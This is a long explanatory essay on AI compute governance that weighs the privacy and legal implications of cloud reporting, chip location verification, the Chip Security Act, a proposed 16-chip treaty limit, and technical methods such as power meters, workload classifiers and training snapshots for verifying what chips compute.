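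Even when a company searches on its own initiative, officials may not look further than the company did without a warrant. This limit is hard to apply when software flags a file and no employee opens it. Two appeals courts have ruled against officials who opened such files without a warrant, and two others have allowed it. If the same split applied to AI training, the government might need a warrant to examine an automatically flagged project in San Francisco but not in Houston.

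#### Whether encryption makes data private

Under the Constitution, something usually counts as a search only if someone expected privacy and the expectation was reasonable. Cloud customers can easily show that they expected privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption with keys that customers can keep themselves. All three also offer confidential computing, which prevents the cloud company from reading data even while the machine is processing it.

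Lu argues that the expectation of privacy is reasonable because encrypting data is like locking a briefcase. Courts have long considered what people do to conceal the contents of a physical container, and one lower court has compared encrypted files to items in an opaque container. Another found that encryption supported an expectation of privacy in a laptop, but allowed the search on other grounds.

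Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued the opposite in 2001. He thought encryption could not create a reasonable expectation of privacy because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. If the police lawfully obtain a letter in Hungarian, they do not need a warrant to translate it. Kerr's critics answer that nobody can realistically guess a modern encryption key the way a translator can learn Hungarian. They think encryption keeps people out as well as disguising the text.

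Lu adds that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital data. In *Riley v. California*, it required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, partly because phones hold so much private information. In *Carpenter v. United States*, it was reluctant to treat phone location records as something people hand over voluntarily, because modern life requires a phone. These cases make her position more plausible than it would have been in 2001, but no court has decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in encrypted data in the cloud.

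Kerr's argument is also strongest when the government already has the encrypted text lawfully and only wants to read it. Under compute monitoring, the government would first have to obtain the data from the cloud company, and the customer may be able to object to that on grounds that do not depend on encryption.

#### Records that customers share, and terms they accept

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied it to the telephone numbers a person dials, but not to what the person says on the call. Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to IP addresses and the addresses on emails. Lu concludes that the doctrine probably also covers usage logs and records of compute purchases, but not encrypted content. The government could therefore probably obtain all the customer details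 in the 2024 draft without a warrant.

Her distinction works well for a monthly bill but less well for a detailed log. If officials could work out from a chip's activity what kind of project it was running, the log would reveal something close to content. In *Carpenter*, the Court protected location records, which were not content either, because they revealed so much about a person's life. A customer could make the same argument about sufficiently detailed usage records.

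The government might also argue that customers consented to a search by accepting the terms of service, but courts are divided on this too. One held that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive had consented by accepting terms that let the company examine and disclose his files. In *United States v. Warshak*, an appeals court held that an email customer kept a reasonable expectation of privacy even though the provider had reserved a right of access. A third court said that users consent only if the terms clearly warn them that the company will help the police.

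The three big cloud companies state in their terms that customers control their data, and none announces that it will monitor content for law enforcement. Lu therefore doubts that the terms would count as consent. Kerr thinks terms of service should be irrelevant to consent, which also favors the customer. But if all three companies added a clear warning to their terms, customers who need large amounts of compute would have little choice but to accept it, and some courts might still call their acceptance voluntary.

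Foreign customers may be unable to use most of these arguments. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. That ruling might not cover data held in an American data centre, but the 2024 draft would have required reports on foreign customers, who probably have the weakest constitutional protection.

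#### Whether the government can force a company to write code

The First Amendment arguments are mainly the cloud companies' to make. The amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship, so a company could object to being forced to report. For ordinary reports, this objection would probably fail, because the government may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information as long as the requirement isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. A customer's name and the size of a training run meet that standard.

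A company required to report whether a model could help criminals would have to decide what counts as malicious and predict what the model can do, possibly without being able to see it. Lu thinks a court might not consider such a report purely factual and might apply a stricter test. This is a serious problem for the 2024 draft, which based the reporting duty partly on a model's capabilities.

If a cloud company has designed its service so that it cannot decrypt the data, a law that demands the data would force it to write new software (a backdoor). The FBI demanded something similar from Apple in 2016 to get into an attacker's iPhone. A judge ordered Apple to help and Apple challenged the order, but the FBI got into the phone another way, and the courts never settled whether the government can force a company to write such software.

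Courts have accepted since the 1990s that computer code can be speech. Lu argues that the code behind encrypted cloud services expresses the companies' public commitment to privacy, so a law requiring them to undermine the encryption would force them to convey a message they reject. Such a law would have to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Public safety is a compelling interest, but in her view a backdoor into everyone's data is far too broad when only a small part of that data might concern a dangerous model. People with bad intentions could also get around the backdoor by adding their own encryption.

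This is probably the least certain part of her analysis. Several legal scholars think that code that only performs a function is not protected speech, and a backdoor that no customer reads looks more like a function than a statement. The cases she relies on concerned academics who wanted to publish encryption code, and the appeals court withdrew the best-known decision. A legislature might also avoid the problem by banning cloud services that the provider cannot inspect. That would not force anyone to write a particular program, but customers would lose just as much privacy.

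Lu recommends that governments limit reports to objective figures and customer details, and she hopes that new hardware can show compliance without revealing anything else. She admits that these limits would also make the reports less useful to regulators. A customer trying to hide a large training run could split it into smaller jobs or rent the chips through shell companies, and the reports she considers lawful might then show nothing unusual.

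## Tracking AI chips and limiting who may hold them

A customer who rents computing power through shell companies may make every report look innocent, but a government can still try to verify where the AI chips physically are. The Chip Security Act would introduce such location checks for chips outside the United States. A government can also limit who may keep AI chips, though only a draft treaty proposes this. Enforcing such a limit would require finding out who holds what.

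### How the timing of a reply shows where a chip is

The best-known method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Recent AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which lets them sign messages with a signature that others can check but not forge. A trusted computer at a known place, called a "landmark server", sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures the delay. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

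Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and the signal's speed is *v*, then the distance *d* to the chip has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

We divide by two because the signal has to go out and come back. A reply after 1 millisecond means that the chip is at most 100 km away, and a reply after 5 milliseconds means at most 500 km. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur buys a chip, and a smuggler takes it to Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 km away. The chip's reply would then take at least about 25 milliseconds to reach a server in Kuala Lumpur, so a reply after 5 milliseconds would rule out Shenzhen, but not Singapore. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, so using several servers narrows the area to where the circles overlap.

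A busy network or a slow signature adds delay, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so the server must be close by. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

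The same article reports an estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. This cost is not a serious objection when compared with the $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that a Financial Times investigation found had secretly reached China in three months.

This is fairly mild surveillance of the chip's owner. The check shows which region a chip is in, but not who is using it or what it is computing. That also makes the check less useful, because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it, and the chip will still pass every location check.

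Nvidia's own software collects more. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program runs on the customer's servers and sends operating data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. It cannot change anything on the servers, but data such as power use may give clues about what a chip is doing. Only the two newest generations of chips, which do not include the H100, add cryptographic proof of their identity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software also uses communication delays, though Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will confirm locations during audits.

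### How the check can fail

A smuggler gains nothing by placing a computer in Kuala Lumpur that forwards the question to Shenzhen, because the signal still has to travel to Shenzhen and back. But if he can extract the secret key from the chip, the computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the answers itself while the chip works in China. He might also bribe whoever runs the landmark server. And he could use a radio link to fool a verifier who assumes that signals travel at fibre speed, since radio signals travel nearly as fast as light in a vacuum. A cautious verifier therefore uses the speed of light in the calculation, so a reply after 1 millisecond only shows that the chip is within 150 km of the server.

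The method also works poorly near borders. A chip in northern Vietnam might be so close to China that no realistic measurement could show which country it was in.

The more common problem is probably a chip that doesn't respond. It may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a firewall. Nvidia's software already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. If 1% of them failed a check in some month for harmless reasons, more than a thousand chips would come under suspicion. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, which could clear many of these chips. But it has not disclosed its enforcement procedures or the penalties for refusing, so a small cloud company can't know what would happen if its chips failed a check.

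### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia and the Chinese government both raised security objections to tracking. After Chinese authorities questioned the safety of Nvidia's processors in 2025, the company said its chips contained no kill switches or back doors and argued that both were bad ideas. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a back door would give someone hidden access to it. Nvidia feared losing business if foreign customers stopped trusting American chips. China has an interest in opposing a system meant to catch smuggling into China, but a data centre in Brazil might share its security concerns.

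Transformer correctly gives the usual reply that timing a signed message to locate a chip requires neither a kill switch nor a back door. But customers also have to trust whoever writes the chip's updates. A company that can install a location check remotely could perhaps install something worse later, even if the first update was harmless.

The bill's history gives some support to this worry. Before introducing it, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he also wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Later versions dropped this. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until officials had studied whether they were feasible.

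Industry groups also argued that the technology was not ready. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This objection has since weakened. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, pointed to working prototypes on H100s and to Nvidia's own statement that software for verifying location was "technically feasible to develop". It also complained that the trade groups wanted proof at global scale before any deployment, which would make the proof impossible to obtain. Alphabet reportedly already uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In November 2026, Nvidia made its software compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", companies that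 specialise in renting out AI chips.

The argument about trust is harder to dismiss. The former congressman who wrote the Townhall article voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he expects chip tracking to have the same effect. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But Huawei's growth at home is weak evidence of what a buyer in Brazil would choose, and American limits on sales to China probably explain more of that growth than tracking does.

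### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), by a vote of 42–0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The House then passed its annual defence bill in July without comparable provisions, as Kasanmascheff reported. The Senate's version included the Act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though Kasanmascheff still described the Senate's chip restrictions as a proposed amendment.

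Eastland reported on 4 December that the Act had been cleared to join the final package, and her sources said it had changed minimally. It had already survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for final changes. Negotiators had not yet released the package's text, so neither chamber had voted on it, but her sources expected the release within days.

The most detailed recent version is the one that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It may differ from the final text. Under this version, the Commerce Department would:

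- report to Congress within 210 days on which security mechanisms are feasible and what they cost;
- issue a final rule within a year, from when advanced AI chips would need a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them;
- choose among on-site audits, statements by trusted companies that all their chips are accounted for, timed messages from a landmark server, and other methods;
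- reconsider after two years whether stronger mechanisms are needed, and require them if it sees fit.

The rules would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. They exempt chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so gaming computers should be exempt too. The text also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a device that disables chips outside a permitted area, or changes to the hardware for verifying location. This is weaker than a ban on those measures, because the same clause leaves the department's other export powers untouched.

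The provision on records probably matters most for privacy. The department may keep a list of covered chips, with the location and current end user of each, and may require anyone in the supply chain to provide this information. If the hobbyist in Lisbon buys a second-hand H100 from a Portuguese firm, an American agency could end up with his name. Under the text, the department should be flexible in countries with data privacy laws, but it decides the details.

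Rehman, who wants faster and stricter enforcement, thinks the list should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. That use would make sense to anyone who supports such a treaty, but it would also be a clear case of function creep, since Congress would have authorised the list to catch smugglers. Rehman also complains that "periodic" audits give a dishonest company time to move its chips, and says industry pressure probably explains why the main deadline grew from 180 days to a year.

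The rule treats companies unevenly. An American cloud company may be able to comply by certifying that it controls its own chips. A Portuguese competitor could do the same only if the department judged it reliable, and might otherwise have to accept audits or timed messages.

The committee's March text required the final rule to include a duty to report chips that fail a check. In the June version, the rule "may" include one and must allow reasonable time for repairs, so a firm is less likely to come under suspicion because of a broken cable. But breaking the rule would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful offenders. The June text also adopts that law's exemption from most of the usual procedures for challenging agency decisions in court. A firm could still raise constitutional objections or defend itself at trial, but it would struggle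 to contest the rule itself beforehand.

### A limit of sixteen chips

The Chip Security Act would let people own as many chips as they could lawfully buy. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty under which countries would prohibit large concentrations of AI chips outside monitored facilities. It gives the example of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

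The limit exists to make the rest of the agreement enforceable. If large training runs are illegal, inspectors need to know that nobody is conducting one at a site they have never visited. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor what the chips computed. They might still own the chips, but could not use them in private.

The table applies the limit to some typical holdings, using Nvidia's published speeds.

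| Holding | H100-equivalents | Position under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming computer with one RTX 4090 | About 0.2 | Far below |
| One server with eight H100s | 8 | Below |
| Two such servers | 16 | Exactly at the limit |
| One server with eight B200s, a newer chip | About 18 | Above |
| Cluster at the threshold of the November rental rule | About 750 | Far above |

Almost every household falls below the limit, including hobbyists with a few second-hand chips. So does a small company that runs an existing model for its staff on one older server. A university with a cluster of a few hundred H100s is well above it, as are most companies that train their own models. Less obviously, a hospital that bought a single new server so that patient records never leave the building would also exceed the limit, and could not keep the server there.

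A fixed limit also becomes stricter in practice as chips improve. Sixteen H100-equivalents meant two servers in 2023 but less than one server of B200s. A legislature could raise the limit, as the US government repeatedly did for supercomputers, but that would defeat its purpose, because even a small cluster can train more capable models as methods improve.

### Finding the chips that people already have

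New chips are fairly easy to track because so few factories make them, but existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and domestic police look for them using supply-chain records, compulsory reports, power consumption data, whistleblowers, and "challenge inspections", in which inspectors demand to see a suspected site. The Chip Security Act would help with chips abroad, but it exempts chips inside the United States, where many of the largest data centres are, so it would not create a list of the chips there.

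This search affects far more people than the limit does, because investigators have to look at many people who have two chips to find the one who has 17. A regulator would also have reason to care about small holdings, since somebody might spread 160 chips over ten apartments and link them through the internet.

Officials tracking AI chips would probably start with purchase records. American officials could probably get these from sellers without a warrant, by the reasoning Lu applies to cloud companies. The records would identify most large buyers, but second-hand cash sales leave little trace.

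Power consumption is much better evidence of a large data centre than of a small cluster. Two servers with eight H100s each together draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, as much as roughly 17 average American homes. That would look strange in an apartment, but a supermarket uses far more. If investigators set the power threshold low enough to find every such cluster, they would also flag workshops, bakeries and cannabis growers.

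In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that agents needed a warrant to measure the heat coming from a man's house, which they had done to find lamps for growing cannabis. In 2018 an appeals court held that a city's collection of electricity readings every 15 minutes was a search, since the readings can reveal what happens inside a home. The court allowed the programme partly because the city was not looking for crimes. A programme to find hidden chips would aim to detect crimes, so it would be harder to defend in court, at least in the case of homes.

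The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent for inspections. It allows challenge inspections, and the American law that implements it generally requires officials to get a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A treaty on AI chips could work the same way. The warrant would protect an owner such as a hospital from arbitrary visits, although it might also give a real violator a few hours to hide something.

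Whistleblowers may be the best way to find a secret project that employs dozens of people, and relying on them requires no searches. But it also gives colleagues a reason to watch each other, as the head of the National Science Foundation expected scientists to do in 1985. A doctoral student who runs an unusual but lawful experiment might attract the same attention.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some people have tried to make limits on chips illegal. In 2025 Montana became the first American state to pass a "right to compute" law, Senate Bill 212. Under the law, any state restriction on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The law defines computational resources very broadly, including both hardware and software.

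This resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws restricting fundamental rights. Courts rarely apply anything like it to property. A state can normally restrict what people own if it has a reasonable purpose, so Montana gave computers unusually strong protection.

A 16-chip limit passed by a state would have trouble meeting this test. Preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, but an owner could argue that the state should license large training runs instead of restricting chips, since most people with 17 chips have no plan to train anything dangerous. The state would have to answer that it can't detect an illegal run unless it knows where the chips are. That is reasonable, but the state would have to prove it, and evidence for such an unfamiliar danger would be hard to present in court.

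Legislators in other states have taken up the idea. In New Hampshire, some proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution, which would be harder to repeal than Montana's statute. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills for states, has promoted a version.

None of these laws could block a valid federal treaty. The US Constitution makes treaties and federal statutes superior to state law, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) that Congress could protect migratory birds under a treaty despite a state's objections. Montana's law might not even conflict with such a treaty, because it protects computing for lawful purposes, and a cluster that federal law prohibits may no longer qualify.

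The federal government would still face other obstacles. Two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve the treaty. After *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), Congress would probably also need to pass a law before courts could enforce the treaty against private owners. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court refused to apply the chemical weapons law to a woman who had tried to poison her husband's lover, because Congress had not clearly said that the law covered such local crimes. A law on chips would therefore need to make clear that it covers places like a hospital's server room. A treaty also cannot override the Constitution, so the limits on searches would still apply, and owners might be entitled to compensation if the government took their chips.

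A state could also refuse to help, because under *Printz v. United States* (1997) Congress cannot order state police to enforce a federal programme. Many states allowed people to buy marijuana openly while it remained illegal under federal law, and there were too few federal agents to stop them. A large data centre is too easy to find for Montana to shelter this way, but the state might shelter people with 20 or 30 chips. Without help from local police, federal agencies would have to rely more on purchase and electricity records, which cover everybody.

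## Checking what the chips are computing

Officials who find a cluster of AI chips still don't know what its owner uses it for, because the same servers can run a chatbot, simulate the climate or train a forbidden model. To enforce a cap on AI training, inspectors would have to tell these uses apart, with methods ranging from power meters to in-person visits. Such inspection is still a proposal, and most of the methods are laboratory prototypes or designs on paper.

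Suppose a hospital group owns four servers with eight H100s each. Those 32 chips are twice the limit of 16 in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so the servers would have to be kept at a monitored site. The group trains a model on its patients' records to predict who will develop sepsis. At 30% of peak speed, the chips perform 10²² FLOP in about 12 days. The treaty would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so a three-week run would be inspected. The group wants to protect its patients' records, the design of a model it may hope to sell, and the privacy of its staff.

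The methods below appear roughly in order of how much of the computation the checking procedure accesses. An inspector may still see very little of what the procedure accesses, and several of the methods depend on that.

### Power meters and network taps

During AI training, many chips calculate at the same time, exchange results and start the next step together, so the total power a data centre draws rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this pattern even when the steps gradually speed up or slow down. The program needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

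On simulated power data, the program found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required about two to four times as much compute for the same result. Nobody has yet shown that this detection method works in a real data centre serving many different customers.

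A meter would show when the hospital group trains AI models and for how long. It would reveal almost nothing about patients, and perhaps nothing about staff except when someone started a job.

But a cap on training counts operations, and a meter is much worse at counting them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

*E* = *r* × *C* + *E*₀

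The inspector measures how much energy a machine uses and wants to know how many operations it performed. Some of the energy goes to other things, such as cooling, and the average energy per operation depends on how the chip does its arithmetic, which the operator controls. In the worst case, measurements on Nvidia A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at its declared settings. One test schedule actually hid at least 41%. When the inspector had every additional form of access the researchers considered, including permission to rerun the declared work, the uncertainty fell to about 6%.

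The inspector can make the meter much more accurate, but only by learning more about the work she is checking. To rerun the hospital group's work, she would need its code and probably its patient records.

Network taps can expose more of what the chips are processing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes devices that log a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips. Trusted computers would then compare the sample with the work the owner declared. For the hospital group, this data could include pieces of patient records and of the model. The researchers therefore want both sides to examine the devices, and they want the owner to limit what the devices can send out.

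The design of suitable taps was listed as unfinished work in 2025. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses how to fingerprint everything that enters and leaves a cluster when the two sides have no processor that both trust. It leaves open how to check that the declared work follows the rules.

### Telling training from inference

Workload classification uses similar signals from individual chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory in use, and trained a program to recognise from them when a chip is training an AI model. Rahman works at MIRI, which drafted the treaty. The method doesn't noticeably slow the chip, whereas a rival method that records more detail adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

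The operator's own software passes on the readings and could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of a single H200 chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used such a sensor, but his program learned only from recordings of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. He tested it on recordings of training, some of it disguised.

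| Study | What the program reads | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine types of chip | 98.2% of runs classified correctly | About 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current drawn by one chip | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current drawn by one chip, compared with recordings of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second samples of training flagged | Also at least 99.9%, but the operator did not adapt to the detector |

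These are good results for such simple signals, but even a small error rate produces many false alarms when many chips are checked. Rahman and Tajdari's program mistook about 3% of other work for training, so a check of 1,000 chips that run chatbots would wrongly flag about 30. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, the hospital group's 32 chips would set off almost 90 alarms a day. One alarm is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and an inspector could combine the signals from several chips before acting. Still, the group would want to know what happens after an alarm, and whether it has to prove its innocence each time.

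Kimpson's method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When he left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That mistake is obvious, but if an operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a problem. Someone therefore has to check that the chip is running what the operator says it is. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect inspectors to need temporary access to the code for this kind of measurement. The sensor may then be unobtrusive for months, but someone has to inspect the hospital group's software first, and probably again whenever the group changes it.

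The raw recordings are more sensitive than the label "training", which contains nothing about a patient. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover models' design and weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and other research that reconstructed users' text from how some models divide that text among their parts. An authority that stored its recordings could analyze them again later with better methods.

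Classification also doesn't show whether the hospital group is training the sepsis model or something else, which is what the inspector most needs to know here. The group has permission to train, so she already expects to see training.

### Snapshots of the model

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out without showing her the model. The Chinchilla of the title is a language model, and later work on verification builds on his design:

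1. At random moments, the chip briefly pauses and copies the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage. It also records a hash of the copy. This is a short code that anyone can check against the copy but that nobody can turn back into it.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of the training run, which includes the data in the order of use, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
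3. An inspector picks chips at random, checks them for tampering and reads the hashes.
4. The owner loads the transcript into a "trusted cluster", an isolated set of computers that both sides have checked. The cluster reruns a few stretches of the training to see whether they lead to the saved versions, then tests whether the run followed the rules.

Only the result of the check has to leave the cluster. The inspector would learn that the hospital group trained the model it declared, without seeing any records or weights.

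She also doesn't have to examine every chip. If a fraction *q* of an owner's chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, the chance that she finds at least one of them among *s* randomly chosen chips is

1 − (1 − *q*)*ˢ*

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses about 3,900 of them for a month to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the 3,900 will have saved at least one, so *q* is about 3.7%. The inspector then needs to check 62 chips a month for a 90% chance of catching the company. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could find runs of this size among ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

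Smaller runs take many more checks to catch. By the same formula, catching a run of 10²⁴ FLOP among those 100,000 chips takes about 630 checks a month, and catching a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 63,000. Random inspection is therefore a plausible way to enforce a ban on very large runs, but it would be a bad way to find projects as small as the hospital group's.

The main drawback for the patients is that the group has to keep the records it trained on and load them into a cluster it doesn't fully control. Shavit notes that owners must keep transcripts of small runs too, because no one can tell from a fragment of a model how large the run was. If a patient asked the hospital to delete her record, the group might have to choose between deleting it and being able to prove compliance.

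Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of Shavit's transcript test, and he left a secure version as an open problem. His method also had no simple way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so owners would have to exempt some chips. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting faked code and data among the unsolved problems.

### Reports that the chip signs

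Confidential computing, which cloud customers already use to hide data from their provider, could also hide it from an inspector. The hospital group and the inspector would first agree on a checking program. The group would supply its encrypted model and records, and the hardware would let only that program read them. The chip would then sign the result to prove that the agreed program produced it. In a related method, the chip signs a certificate stating which code and data produced a model.

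Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy first among the unintended consequences of governing compute. They also warn that monitoring may create stores of information that attract criminals and spies. They hope for a check that reveals only compliance, which could be done by reporting "just a single bit of information that indicates compliance".

This would be a great improvement on letting an inspector read the files, but even a single bit can be damaging. The answer to "Did this training run stay below 10²⁴ FLOP?" reveals nothing about any patient, but the answer to "Do the records include a senator with HIV?" can expose one. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one person among a million, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. So the hospital group has to control which questions the program may ask, as well as how much information comes out.

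Baker and colleagues note that an inspector may want to keep some test questions secret so that the owner cannot prepare for them, but then the owner cannot check that the questions are appropriate. They suggest that the agreed program could restrict the kinds of tests the inspector may run. The owner would then have to trust those restrictions instead of reading the questions.

This method is further along than most. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a developer of privacy technology. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the hardware could withstand attacks by a determined state. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies. Manufacturers often cannot repair such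 flaws in finished chips, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. In the hospital group's case, someone who exploited a flaw might both steal the records and falsify the report.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way for one party to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It would remove much of the need to trust the chip. In principle, the hospital group could prove to the inspector that it produced its model by applying an approved training procedure to records it keeps secret. Of all the methods, this one would show her the least about patients, trade secrets and staff.

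Proving what chips have computed is a long way from use on large models. In 2023 Shavit rejected cryptographic proofs for the largest training runs because they made the computation far too inefficient. In 2026 Kimpson and colleagues pointed out that existing proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation. They also cited a study in which a "hollow" model passed zero-knowledge proofs of inference using little compute.

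Even a perfect proof about the sepsis model would not show that the servers had done nothing else that month. The inspector would need another method to account for the remaining time, perhaps a power meter, and would again face the problem of estimating operations from energy.

### Inspectors in the building

Sending human inspectors requires the least new technology. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, because they think reliable checks will probably require it. They hope tamper-resistant features in the chips will later allow fewer intrusive inspections. Inspectors would also check that training runs of the hospital group's size use only approved methods, such as those on a list.

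How much an inspector learns depends on what she has to check. If she only compares serial numbers and looks for signs of tampering, she learns which chips the owner has and what condition they are in. Shavit suggests that owners could also remove the storage and send the chips to a neutral site, so that she never enters their data centre. If she has to confirm which program is running, she will probably see some of the owner's code, and perhaps private data such as a patient's name.

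The staff lose more privacy here than under any other method. A meter doesn't know who is on shift, but an inspector sees who works there, hears what they talk about and may remember who seemed nervous. Baker and colleagues propose that the owner's representatives accompany her at all times, as in nuclear inspections. This protects the hospital group's secrets, but it does less for an employee who would like to report something and now has her employer standing next to the inspector. (The draft treaty also provides for interviews with researchers, which raise separate problems.)

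Inspectors can start visiting long before the technical methods are ready, but visits are easier to evade. An inspector can't tell what a server is computing by looking at it, and one who comes once a month misses what happens between visits. She could also take a bribe or be a spy. The technical methods might reduce these risks, and Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified. But they expect skilled opponents to get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. They also designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their optimism doesn't extend to a cluster of 32 chips.

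### Whether governments would choose the private version

Even if engineers solved all of these problems, critics of compute monitoring doubt that governments would install the version that reveals the least. They argue that an agency that has put equipment into data centres will want to learn as much as it can, and can always say that a more revealing method is cheaper or harder to fool. They add that monitoring would become more invasive if developers learned to train large models over the internet on scattered chips. On this view, we should judge the proposal by the system governments are likely to build, and a research design that protects privacy is weak evidence of what that system would be.

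The draft treaty gives this objection some support. It would begin with intrusive inspections, with the aim of making them less intrusive eventually. Officials who were used to physical access might not give it up when a better chip arrived.

The best reply is that the parties to such an agreement have selfish reasons to insist on secrecy. Neither the United States nor China would let the other's inspectors copy the weights of its best models, and an AI company would fight a system that could leak its most valuable property to a competitor. Baker and colleagues note that states have historically agreed to arms control only if their secrets were protected. Sastry and colleagues give the example of "information barriers", which let inspectors confirm certain facts about a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. Shavit adds that very strict checks may make states less willing to comply.

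This reply is strong when one state inspects another, because a treaty that exposed everyone's models would probably never come into force. The realistic choice may be between a system that protects privacy and no system at all. Protecting privacy is sometimes cheaper too, since the simple readings that Rahman and Tajdari use cost far less to collect than a detailed record of each program.

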